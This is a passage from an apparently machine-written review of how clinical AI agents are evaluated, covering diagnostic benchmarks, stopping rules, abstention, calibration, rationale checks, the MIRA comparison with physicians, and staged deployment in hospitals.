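Running the same cases with and without the facts supplied shows how much accuracy an agent loses when it has to gather them itself. Chen and colleagues did this in GPAgentBench-2K, the general practice benchmark. Models' diagnostic accuracy fell by 4.1 points on average when they had to question the patient instead of reading the patient's answers at the start. It fell by another 7.0 points when they also had to choose the tests.

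*KlinikeBench* grades the questions an agent asks and the tools it uses. For a typical case, clinicians listed four topics that the agent must raise and five tools that it must use. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of the cases correctly but used all the required tools in only 8.7%. This gap is weak evidence that the correct diagnoses were lucky guesses, because an agent that recognises a disease from the history may not need every tool on the list. The grader also gives no credit for a topic that only the patient raises, so an agent can fail for sensibly not asking about something the patient has already mentioned.

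*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SDBench, a benchmark that charges agents for the tests they order. This penalises excessive testing, which a list of required questions can't do. SDBench turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and provides only the information the agent requests.

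At first, the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when the agent requested a test that was not in the published case. This hinted to the agent that it was on the wrong track, so Nori and colleagues had the Gatekeeper invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, and most test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system.

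| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, a low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians were generalists who could not look anything up, so their score is a poor guide to how a hospital team would do. MAI-DxO is Microsoft's own system, in which one model (here o3) plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand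 sanitiser and got the diagnosis right for $795.

Reporting accuracy and cost together lets a hospital work out what extra accuracy costs. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO costs $4,787 more per patient than the cheap version and gets 5.6 more diagnoses right per 100 patients, or about $85,000 per additional correct diagnosis. That may be worth paying to diagnose a curable cancer but not a condition that will pass by itself.

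Dividing a saving by the number of extra errors can make it look less attractive. *CDPR* (2026) describes a small model trained to choose tests. On one private set of cases, it cost $16.58 per patient, compared with $263.17 for a larger model, and was about four percentage points less accurate. *CDPR* presents this as a favourable trade. Over 100 patients, the small model would save about $24,700 and add about four wrong diagnoses, which is roughly $6,200 saved per extra error. Training can also improve both cost and accuracy. In *MedAction* (2026), which uses US Medicare fees, a trained model correctly diagnosed 70% of 100 hard cases at $1,011 per case, compared with 62% at $1,162 for o3-mini.

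Dollar figures from different benchmarks are not comparable, because each benchmark has its own cases and prices. In *GraphDx* (2026), for example, a language model estimates the price of every test. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) criticises SDBench for letting agents request tests in free text, which makes their choices harder to audit. Its own agent chooses from a fixed set of evidence types.

The price of a test is also an imperfect measure of its burden on the patient. For the patient with a possible clot, the main harm from a scan is the delay, which SDBench does not count. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that SDBench includes no healthy patients. An agent that keeps testing until it finds something rare is charged for the tests, but it has no healthy patients to misdiagnose.

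AgentClinic limits the number of exchanges instead of charging for them. Two papers published in 2026 report results for models released in 2025 or earlier. In the journal version of the AgentClinic paper, Schmidgall and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.9% on cases built from hospital records and 62.1% on cases built from exam questions. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, gave Llama 4 extra tools and instructions to work like a physician's assistant. Its accuracy on the exam-based cases rose from 51.4% to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and it processed more than eleven times as much text.

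In the same study, GPT-4.1 scored 2.5% to 3.3% on cases with images, because in more than 90% of them it reached the limit of 20 exchanges without giving a diagnosis. An agent therefore also has to recognise when to stop asking questions and give a diagnosis.

### Knowing when to stop

Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, built a stopping rule into the harness. EviDx puts no price on tests. Instead, the agent reports a probability for each disease it is considering, and the harness calculates the entropy, a measure of how spread out those probabilities are:

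H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when it considers two diseases equally likely. The harness also tracks coverage, the share of the record's sections that the agent has opened. It lets the agent finish only if entropy is low enough and coverage is high enough. Both limits loosen as the case goes on.

In one case of bleeding from the gut, a small model tried to finish after a scan came back negative. Its entropy was 1.16, just above the limit of 1.15, and it had opened only 35% of the record. The harness made it keep looking, and it found the right diagnosis, a pouch in the wall of the intestine. Without the rule, the same model had stopped and given the wrong diagnosis.

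The average effect was smaller. On 100 cases from the *JAMA* journals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right disease in 46 without the stopping rule and 50 with it. Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, improved only from 7 to 10. The harness blocked 492 of its attempts to finish, but making a model look further doesn't supply medical knowledge it lacks.

Entropy also ignores how dangerous each disease is. An agent that gives a pulled muscle a 95% chance and an aortic tear 5% has an entropy of only 0.29, so it could stop, even though a 5% chance of a fatal tear is a good reason to order a scan. An agent that overstates its confidence will also meet the entropy limit too easily. Coverage is flawed too, because an agent can raise it by opening irrelevant sections.

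### Revising a belief

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested whether new facts improved diagnoses by comparing each model's first-round and third-round diagnoses in about 20 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight early mistakes and abandoned three of its 12 correct diagnoses. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected none of its nine early mistakes and abandoned six of its ten correct diagnoses. Across 18 models, 64 diagnoses went from wrong to right and 92 went from right to wrong.

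With so few cases, the ranking of individual models is unreliable. The counts also mix two abilities, because an agent can change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one by misreading a new fact or by failing to ask for the relevant one. To test belief revision alone, the developer has to give the agent the relevant fact.

Bayes' rule gives the right size of the change:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

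The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a finding is in people with the disease as in people without it. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of an aortic tear, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the doctor finds that blood pressure differs between the arms. If this finding were six times as common with a tear, the odds would become 6 to 4, which is a 60% chance. A developer can ask the agent for its probability before and after the finding and compare the change with the one calculated from the likelihood ratio.

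For most findings, nobody knows the ratio that precisely. Medical schools use a coarser method, the script concordance test. *A digital recipe for enhancing clinical reasoning* lists the four parts of each question: a patient, a possible diagnosis or action, a new fact, and a five-point scale for rating how the fact changes the judgement. The scale might run from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

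No single answer is correct, so agents are scored against a panel of clinicians who took the test first. The usual rule scores each answer by dividing the number of clinicians who chose it by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose ten clinicians judge how the difference in blood pressure affects the chance of a clot, and seven choose −1, two choose −2 and one chooses 0. An agent then gets 1 point for −1, 0.29 for −2, 0.14 for 0 and nothing for any other answer.

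Warner and colleagues include 750 such questions from ten international sets in their Medmarks suite. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency care, cites a study in which four leading models of the time consistently did worse than expert clinicians on these 750 questions.

An agent can score lower without having worse judgement. In the example, an agent that answers −2 agrees with most of the panel about the direction of the change but still loses 71% of the credit. It may use "much less likely" for a change that the panel would call "less likely". The scoring also rewards agreement with the panel, so if most of the panel misjudges a finding, an agent that gets it right loses points.

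Small panels make this worse. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* notes that it takes time to recruit several specialists who will answer carefully and consistently. *ER-Reason* used three emergency physicians. Under the usual rule, if three physicians each gave a different answer, all three answers would earn full credit, even if one was −2 and another +2. Developers can reduce these problems by using findings with well-studied likelihood ratios for some questions and scoring only the direction of the change for others.

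### Declining to decide

In HealthCraft's restraint tasks, an agent should withhold a treatment because the facts weigh against it. Abstention instead means declining to give a verdict, or passing the case to a person, because the facts don't settle the question.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of abstention. Agents audit the records of past hospital patients, using tools to search notes and results, run calculations and read clinical guidelines. The benchmark applies each of 25 kinds of audit question to 30 patients, making 750 cases in total. The agent answers yes, no, "Indeterminate: Lack of Data" or "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous".

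One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The evidence is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If it rose enough, the answer is yes. If at least two readings after the scan show no such rise, the answer is no. If nobody measured creatinine after the scan, the case lacks data. If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, the case is medically ambiguous because the readings reflect the dialysis as well as the kidneys. Separating the last two categories is useful because a further test or record might settle a case that lacks data, whereas an ambiguous case needs an expert.

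Clinicians also listed forbidden shortcuts for each question, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. The 16 systems gave the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower when right verdicts reached by a forbidden shortcut did not count. The counts in the last column are based on 150 cases that called for an abstention and 600 that called for a yes or no, totals inferred from the percentages.

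| System | Right verdict | Right, with no forbidden shortcut | Gave a yes or no when it should have abstained | Abstained when the record settled the case | Total abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 165 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 185 |
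| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 130 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 14.0% | 165 |

Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too seldom, because all 16 had a higher error rate on the cases that called for abstention than on the others. But the two groups of cases differ in size, so a higher error rate need not mean more errors. Claude Opus 5 gave a verdict in 48 cases where it should have abstained and abstained needlessly in 63, so it abstained 165 times when only 150 cases called for it. Seven of the 16 systems likewise abstained more often than the cases called for. The main problem with these systems is that they abstain on the wrong cases, though they may still need to abstain more if a wrong verdict does much more harm than a needless referral.

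Chatrath and colleagues deliberately included many unsettled cases, but a hospital may have few. If only 5% of its audits were unsettled and Opus 5 kept the same error rates, it would pass about 134 of every 1,000 cases to reviewers, including 100 that the record already settled. Reviewers who kept receiving settled cases might stop reading them carefully.

The reference verdicts come mostly from AI. Three systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each case with access to the full criteria, and the majority verdict became the reference. All three agreed on 556 cases, and they split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three differed.

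Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with the reference in all 46 unanimous cases but in only 18 of 24 split ones. If a quarter of all split verdicts are wrong, the errors affect about 46 cases, or 6% of the benchmark, which is more than the gap between many of the systems. The clinicians also worked from the three systems' reports instead of the records, so they could easily have missed a fact that all three had overlooked. GPT-5.5, which ranked first, had also voted on the answers and graded the use of shortcuts.

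Some of the errors may reflect rules specific to the benchmark. In the kidney question, an agent that finds one normal reading after the scan and answers no counts as answering too early, because the criteria require two. The question given to the agents defines a significant rise but apparently does not mention this requirement. A cautious auditor might want a second reading, but an agent that accepts one has not necessarily misjudged the evidence.

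Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 72% more at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, but its accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on a subset of 148 cases. Five systems also judged each of those cases three times, and gave the same wrong verdict every time in 13.5% to 20.9% of them. A hospital therefore can't rely on asking again to find doubtful verdicts.

### Stating a probability

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in about 80% of the cases where its stated confidence is 80%. If an agent's confidence is reliable in this way, a hospital can use it to decide which cases a person should review.

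The Brier score measures the quality of such statements:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that verdict i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose three agents each judge 100 cases and get 80 right.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% every time | 0.160 | 0 |
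| B | 99% every time | 0.196 | 0.19 |
| C | 98% in 50 cases (49 right), 62% in the other 50 (31 right) | 0.128 | 0 |

Agent B is as accurate as A but overconfident, so each of its 20 errors adds 0.98 to the sum, compared with 0.64 for A. The last column gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when verdicts are grouped by stated confidence. It doesn't distinguish A from C, although C is far more useful because its stated confidence separates doubtful cases from clear ones.

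Suppose a wrong verdict is as bad as ten unnecessary reviews, so a person should review any case with more than a 10% chance of error. This cutoff follows the same reasoning as a treatment threshold, but applies to asking for help. Based on their own estimates of error, A would refer all 100 cases to a reviewer, B would refer none and leave 20 errors, and C would refer 50 and leave one error among the rest. If the reviewer catches every error in the referred cases, the total burden is equivalent to 100 reviews for A, 200 for B and 60 for C.

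In CliniCARE-Bench, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.046 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.262 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 5 (0.064) and GPT-5.5 (0.090) were also well calibrated, but GPT-5.6 Sol had an error of 0.194, although it was nearly as accurate as Sonnet 5. The three Gemini systems used only a few different confidence values, so their stated confidence was little help in sorting cases. A hospital choosing between agents of similar accuracy has good reason to prefer the better calibrated one, but it should also check the Brier score or count how many errors remain after a person reviews the fifth of cases in which the agent is least confident.

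### What a written rationale proves

An agent's explanation seems to be the most direct evidence of its judgement. It can reveal an invented fact or a missing check, especially if the grader compares it with the log. For example, Chatrath and colleagues' grader credits an agent for a reported step only if the log shows that the agent took it.

An explanation can still differ sharply from the verdict, as one case in CliniCARE-Bench shows. A patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen and had become confused. Infection of the fluid can cause such confusion, but nobody had taken a sample, so the right verdict was that there was not enough data. Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, and seven of them said infection had been ruled out.

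GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system credited with pointing out that doctors had skipped an important check, but it wrongly answered no, with 88% confidence. The three systems with the right verdict met none of the criteria for a sound investigation. A grader who read only the verdicts would have failed GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its explanation would have ranked highly.

In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) test written reasoning by swapping steps, changing numbers or removing a key observation. A language model scores the text before and after these changes. This can show whether the scoring detects bad reasoning, but not whether the agent used the reasoning, because the researchers change the text only after the agent has answered.

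A better test is to change a fact in the case before the agent starts, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. Suppose an agent gives the breathless patient a blood thinner and writes that a tear is unlikely because blood pressure is the same in both arms. The developer then reruns the case with a large difference in blood pressure between the arms and everything else unchanged.

| What changes in the second run | Likely explanation |
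|---|---|
| The explanation and the order | The finding affected the decision |
| The explanation only | The agent noticed the finding but did not act on it |
| The order only | The finding affected the decision, but the explanation leaves it out |
| Neither | The agent overlooked or ignored the finding |

The developer needs several runs of each version because the order may vary by chance. A patient who is collapsing might need the same treatment either way, so an unchanged order is not always a fault. The developer should therefore change a fact that clinicians agree ought to reverse the decision. If both the explanation and the order change, the test shows that the finding mattered, but not that the agent followed the steps it wrote down.

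### When passing the case on is also a decision

Abstaining in an audit leaves the patient no worse off because the hospital stay is over, but an agent that stops and calls a doctor in an emergency leaves the patient untreated until the doctor arrives. If the patient probably has a clot and the doctor takes 40 minutes, that may be the most dangerous choice available. GPAgentBench-2K penalises unnecessary referrals, but a referral ends the case, so the benchmark doesn't measure what happens to the patient during the wait. A benchmark for emergency agents has to specify who answers the call, how long they take and how the patient's condition changes in the meantime.

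These tests also don't connect the agent's beliefs to its orders. SDBench ends with a diagnosis, and a script concordance test supplies the new fact and asks only for a judgement. In the chest-pain case, a developer could record the agent's probabilities for a clot and a tear after every result, then compare them with its final order. If the agent never checked the blood pressure in both arms, it chose its questions badly. If it found a difference between the arms and still thought a tear unlikely, it revised its belief badly. If it thought a tear likely and gave the blood thinner anyway, it weighed the risks badly. Asking for probabilities may make an agent more careful, so some runs should leave the question out.

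## Comparing the agent with physicians

GPT-5.5 completed 46% of PhysicianBench's tasks in a single attempt. That is far behind physicians if they would complete 95% of the tasks, but close behind if they would complete 50%, in which case the agent's low score mostly reflects hard tasks or a strict rubric.

Either figure is plausible, because the average task has 6.7 criteria and an attempt must meet all of them to succeed. A doctor who met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 49% of the tasks. Completing 95% would require meeting each criterion about 99.2% of the time.

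The published results don't establish how the agent compares with physicians. Eleven physicians reviewed Liu and colleagues' tasks, but Liu and colleagues do not report that any of them attempted one. The reviewers also had a summary of the correct solution. Dent reports HealthCraft results only for language models. AgentClinic and SDBench include physicians, but both tests end with a diagnosis.

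### The MIRA study

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) compared an agent called MIRA with ten physicians on emergency cases that continue through treatment to admission. MIRA runs on an older model, GPT-4o, from 2024.

MIRA works in a sandboxed record with no connection to a real hospital. It starts with the patient's main complaint and questions a simulated patient, which is given only the history from a real patient's notes. It can then request an examination, order tests and scans, prescribe drugs, book procedures and admit the patient with a diagnosis. The test results come from the real patient's first 24 hours in hospital.

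The 574 cases come from a Boston hospital and date from 2008 to 2019. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a clot in the lung or pancreatic cancer. MIRA was not given this list of possible diagnoses. It diagnosed 88.9% of the cases correctly, with accuracy ranging from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis.

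Two groups of physicians in Germany worked through 311 of the same cases. One group had four board-certified specialists with seven to 11 years of practice. The other had four doctors still in specialist training, plus a radiologist and a cancer specialist. Within each group, only one doctor saw each case.

| | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy | Requested an examination | Recorded blood tests ordered |
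|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 273 | 87.8% | 97.1% | 51.1% |
| Board-certified group | 243 | 78.1% | 87.8% | 28.3% |
| Mixed group | 221 | 71.1% | 88.4% | 34.6% |

MIRA's lead of 30 cases over the board-certified group is too large to attribute to an unlucky choice of patients, but an unlucky choice of doctors is harder to rule out. The significance test accounts for chance in the selection of cases but not of doctors. The group had four doctors, who handled about 78 cases each, so its 78% average could come from three who scored 85% and one who scored 57%.

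MIRA also did better on treatment. Among patients whom both sides had diagnosed correctly, it requested 53.5% of the procedures in the hospital's record, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified group. The rate at which its prescriptions followed guidelines was also higher, by an average of 35 percentage points.

### The safety review and the admission test

A board-certified physician checked MIRA's orders for 56 patients, without knowing whether the agent or a doctor had written them. The physician looked for severe drug interactions, doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys, allergies, risks to the heart rhythm, unsafe opioid prescriptions and duplicate drugs, and found only three duplicates, all of which the physician considered clinically reasonable. In a separate check of 468 prescriptions, the most common error was the wrong route, such as giving a drug by mouth instead of into a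 vein. This occurred in 15 prescriptions.

The review did not rule out a harm rate of about 5%. It also covered only a fixed list of prescribing hazards, so it would not count harm from a missed diagnosis. The physician could mark an order as "likely safe" when nothing in the record contradicted it, which is weaker than having evidence that the order was safe.

The hospital had admitted all 574 patients, so the main test could not show whether MIRA would recognise someone who could go home. Ferber and colleagues therefore created 80 more cases of pneumonia or a clot in the lung by writing four versions of each of 20 real patients' cases. They used established clinical criteria to decide who needed admission, and gave MIRA the findings but not the risk scores that doctors normally calculate from them.

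| Condition | Needed admission | Of these, MIRA admitted | Could go home | Of these, MIRA sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 18 | 18 | 22 | 19 |
| Clot in the lung | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 |

MIRA missed none of the 38 needed admissions. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 7.6%, and possibly higher because some cases are versions of the same patient and so are not independent. Its specificity, the share of patients it sent home among those fit to go home, was 0.86 for pneumonia and 0.70 for clots.

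Ferber and colleagues ran this test only on the agent, so we cannot tell whether its 0.70 is worse than ordinary practice. Six unnecessary admissions among 20 patients would fill a lot of beds, but cautious doctors also admit some patients who could have gone home.

### "Continue home meds"

*Nature* also published the reviewers' reports and the team's replies in a *Peer Review File*. In the first version of the study, the agent matched 94.6% of the medicines patients were already taking at home, while the physicians matched 5.1%.

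The scoring gave credit only for drugs listed one by one. Emergency doctors often write "continue home meds" and leave the full list to the ward, and the scoring counted this as no match. The agent's prompt required it to list every drug, so one reviewer concluded that the gap between the agent and the physicians reflected compliance with a prompt rather than clinical competence.

The team replied that it had asked the doctors to list the drugs too, but it changed the scoring to give the shorthand full credit. Even then, the newly recruited board-certified doctors differed from the hospital's record in 11.5% of decisions. The figures are not strictly comparable because the doctors were different, but the scoring rule probably produced most of the original 90-point gap.

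The reviewers also wanted a penalty for listing drugs that the patient was not taking. At first the team refused, because a simple count would treat necessary new prescriptions as errors. It later excluded the justified additions by hand and found that the agent and both groups of doctors listed almost no wrong drugs. By the final version, the team agreed that the test measured how completely someone fills in a list and moved the comparison with physicians to the supplement. An agent that drafts this list could still save time, since somebody has to write it before the ward can give the drugs.

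### What the other objections changed

The first version compared the agent only with the mixed group. Reviewers objected that four of its six doctors were still in training and that none was an emergency specialist. The team then recruited the board-certified group, which reduced the agent's lead in diagnosis from 16.7 points to 9.7, so more than 40% of the original lead depended on which doctors took part. The study still has no emergency specialists, because Germany has no such qualification. The team argued that the mixed group resembled the usual staff of a German emergency department. Such a group is a reasonable baseline for a German hospital but not for one where emergency specialists run the department.

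Another reviewer objected that the study had removed patients with an ambiguous diagnosis. The team answered that it had excluded only 26 of 600 cases at the manual stage, all because essential information was missing, such as a chest X-ray taken at another hospital. That reason is fair, but an earlier, automatic stage had already kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched their final one. This removed patients whom the hospital had first misdiagnosed, who are among those a second opinion would help most.

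The study included only patients whom the treating doctors in Boston had diagnosed correctly in the emergency department, so those doctors' perfect record on these cases does not measure their ordinary accuracy. The board-certified physicians scored 78.1% on the same kind of patient, which suggests that the simulation made the work harder.

One reviewer had made a similar point, describing the task as optimised for an AI agent and not for a human. The team replied that both sides had the same tools and information, that the doctors' screen imitated hospital software, and that only the agent had a limit of 20 conversational turns. This is true, but the same conditions can disadvantage one side more than the other. Doctors had to pick individual blood tests from a list of 246, without the panels that let them order a dozen at once in a hospital, whereas a program can list 20 tests as easily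 as five. Doctors also lost the chance to see whether the patient was pale or in pain, which the agent never has. They did not request an examination in about 12% of cases, although a doctor on a ward would rarely skip one.

The reviewers suggested asking the physicians how realistic the simulation was. The team declined because too much time had passed for reliable answers, and argued that completing the tasks was implicit evidence of realism. That is weak evidence, since people can finish a task even in software that slows them down.

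A reviewer suspected that the simulated patient would be a "perfect historian" because it was based on a tidy discharge summary. The team checked all 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis too early. It also pointed to tests with anxious patients, patients convinced that they had cancer, and patients who spoke only German or French. MIRA's accuracy fell in all six test conditions, by 1.2 to 10 points, although the team reported no loss of performance. The largest fall, in a condition labelled sex bias, could be due to chance once the six comparisons are taken into account, but with 80 cases per condition, the tests are too small to establish that performance was stable.

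The language models that graded the answers belonged to the same family as the agent, so they might have favoured its style. To resolve this objection, a physician re-marked 200 diagnoses without knowing the source of each answer, and agreed with the model judge on 96.5%. There was no sign of favouritism in the 37 patients for whom both an agent's and a doctor's answer were available.

### Two readings of the result

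The result can be read as good evidence for the agent. An old model made fewer diagnostic errors than two groups of doctors who had access to the same facts and could ask as many questions as they wanted. It kept its lead against the more experienced doctors and after an independent check of the grading. Newer models are much stronger, so a current agent would probably do at least as well.

The comparison can also be read mainly as evidence about the software. MIRA requested more examinations and nearly twice as many of the recorded blood tests as the board-certified group, so it may have outperformed them by being more thorough in a setting that didn't penalize extra requests. Another physician who read the complete data for 90 cases agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. The doctors in the study may therefore have lost most of their accuracy in gathering the facts rather than interpreting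 them, although agreeing with a recorded diagnosis is easier than reaching one. The records may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Ferber and colleagues consider this unlikely because researchers have to register for access, but they accept that the scores may be an upper bound.

Both readings fit the data. The study is fairly strong evidence that an agent can collect and interpret written information about common emergencies as well as doctors using the same screen, but weak evidence that it would outperform those doctors at the bedside. Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start with narrower tasks, such as drafting medication lists and test orders for a doctor to review.

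### Conditions of a fair comparison

The agent and the physicians should both have the information that would be available in the role the developer intends for the agent. If the agent would draft potassium orders from the patient's record, the record is enough. If it would assess patients with chest pain, the physicians should be able to see and examine the patients, even though the agent can't, because the hospital would give up that ability by using the agent.

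The doctors also need tools they know. A developer can let them practise until they stop making mistakes with the software, or let them dictate their orders to an assistant who enters them. The grader should then score each order by its meaning, so that accepted shorthand earns the same credit as a full list.

The comparison should use doctors who do the job in question. PhysicianBench covers 21 specialties, but most of its 11 reviewers worked in internal medicine. An endocrinologist would be the right comparison for the patient who makes too little cortisol, and a primary care doctor would show what happens when no specialist is available. Several doctors should also attempt some of the same cases. Ferber and colleagues gave each case to only one doctor because a real patient has one doctor at a time, but this meant they could not tell whether a poor result was due to a weak doctor or a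 hard set of cases.

Graders should not know whether the agent or a physician produced an answer. Even with the names removed, they can tell the two apart if one writes long, complete lists and the other writes in fragments, so the developer should put all the answers into the same format before grading.

Finally, the score has to penalise unnecessary actions as well as omissions. Ferber and colleagues compared each set of orders with the hospital's record using the Tversky distance:

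distance = 1 − c / (c + 2e + m)

Here c is the number of tests in both, e is the number of extra tests and m is the number missed. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and an extra test counts twice as much as a missed one. For blood tests, MIRA's distance was 0.607 and the board-certified group's was 0.784, so MIRA was closer to the record.

This penalty still favours heavy testing when the record is long. The average patient had about 36 blood measurements. A doctor who orders ten of them and nothing else has a distance of 0.72, while an agent that orders 18 of them and five others has a distance of 0.61. The agent scores better even if the ten tests were enough to make the diagnosis. It would be fairer to ask clinicians, before they see either side's orders, which tests could have changed the patient's care. The grader could then count each test on that list that was not ordered as an omission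 and each order outside it as overuse.

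## Testing with patients and deciding what to permit

Even a fair comparison with physicians can't show what happens once patients depend on an agent. A hospital can find out in four stages. The agent first works silently on live cases, then proposes actions for a clinician to approve, then takes part in a controlled trial, and finally acts alone within set limits while staff monitor it.

### Silent running

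During silent running, the agent reads live records and writes the orders it would place, but the software never sends them. Suppose the potassium agent does this for a month on a general ward. The developer would learn how many patients there have kidney disease, how often results arrive late and how often the server times out, whereas in a benchmark the author chooses these figures.

When the agent and the doctor disagree, either may be wrong. Clinicians should therefore review those cases without knowing whether the agent or the doctor wrote each order. They should also review some cases in which the two agree, because an agent and a doctor can make the same mistake.

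During silent running, only the doctor's orders reach the patient, so the agent is never tested on the results of its own orders. If the agent would have given 30 milliequivalents and the doctor gives 60, the next blood result reflects the doctor's dose. Silent running also doesn't show how doctors would handle the agent's drafts.

### Approval of every action

Live use exposes problems in how people and software work together. Shah and colleagues collected 107 comments from clinicians who used Hyperscribe, the agent that turns recorded consultations into record entries, between September and December 2025. One clinician reported that it had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Twenty-two comments concerned the controls and the workflow, including one about a recording that the clinician could not stop while it was paused. The rubrics could not detect such faults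 because they graded only the finished note. Problems under investigation include one patient's data contaminating another's, and the cause is still unclear.

Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while favourable comments rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their repairs worked. The evidence is weak because the comments came from early users who chose to write them, and the percentages could be based on as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December.

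In separate tests on 823 cases, Hyperscribe's median rubric score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions. Nearly all of the rise came with one update of the underlying language models, while new instructions and data formats had little effect. A vendor can therefore change an agent's behaviour substantially with a single update, and the next update may make the agent worse, so a hospital should approve each version separately.

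Approval protects patients only if clinicians notice the agent's errors. A hospital can measure this by planting a few deliberately wrong drafts among the real ones and counting how many the clinicians approve, as long as the software blocks the planted orders even when a clinician approves them. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's own, or the count won't reliably measure how often clinicians miss real errors.

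### Controlled trials

Unlike approval records, a trial can show whether the agent improves patients' outcomes, because it compares similar people treated with and without it, ideally assigned at random.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their own choice. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten and judged what might be wrong and what to do about it. In this trial, which Raman and colleagues reanalysed, people using the models identified far fewer conditions than the models did alone.

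People with a model did no better than the control group, who had none, at identifying the condition or choosing what to do. Testing the models alone could not have shown this. In 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues inspected, people often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and the model sometimes misled them. The participants were not ill and the models are now old, so the numbers do not apply to a current agent working with a doctor, but the trial still shows that a tool can be accurate without helping its users.

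*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Kenya that came closer to ordinary care. It was written by staff of OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics. A language model checked clinicians' work during visits and warned them of possible errors, but the clinicians made every decision. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly by whether or not their clinician had the tool. Many primary care patients recover anyway, so detecting even a useful tool's effect on health may require a very large trial or sicker patients.

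Neither study tested an agent that acts. In November, Ardic (2026) reviewed the evidence on clinical agents and found mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual work, with relatively little evaluation in routine care.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the agent that ranks highest on a benchmark also gives the best results for patients. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical knowledge tests nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people, but testing the ranking would require several agents in the same setting. Silent running, in which the agents' orders have no effect, is the cheapest way to start. A hospital could run five agents on the same patients and check whether clinicians' ranking of the orders matches the benchmark's ranking of the agents.

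A trial can usually detect a common benefit sooner than a rare harm. Suppose 20% of patients currently run out of a regular medicine. With about 900 patients in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. If 1% of patients are seriously injured by their medicines, a trial would need about 4,900 in each group to have the same chance of ruling out a rise to 1.5%.

### Utah's renewal pilot

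Since January 2026, Utah has let an agent made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

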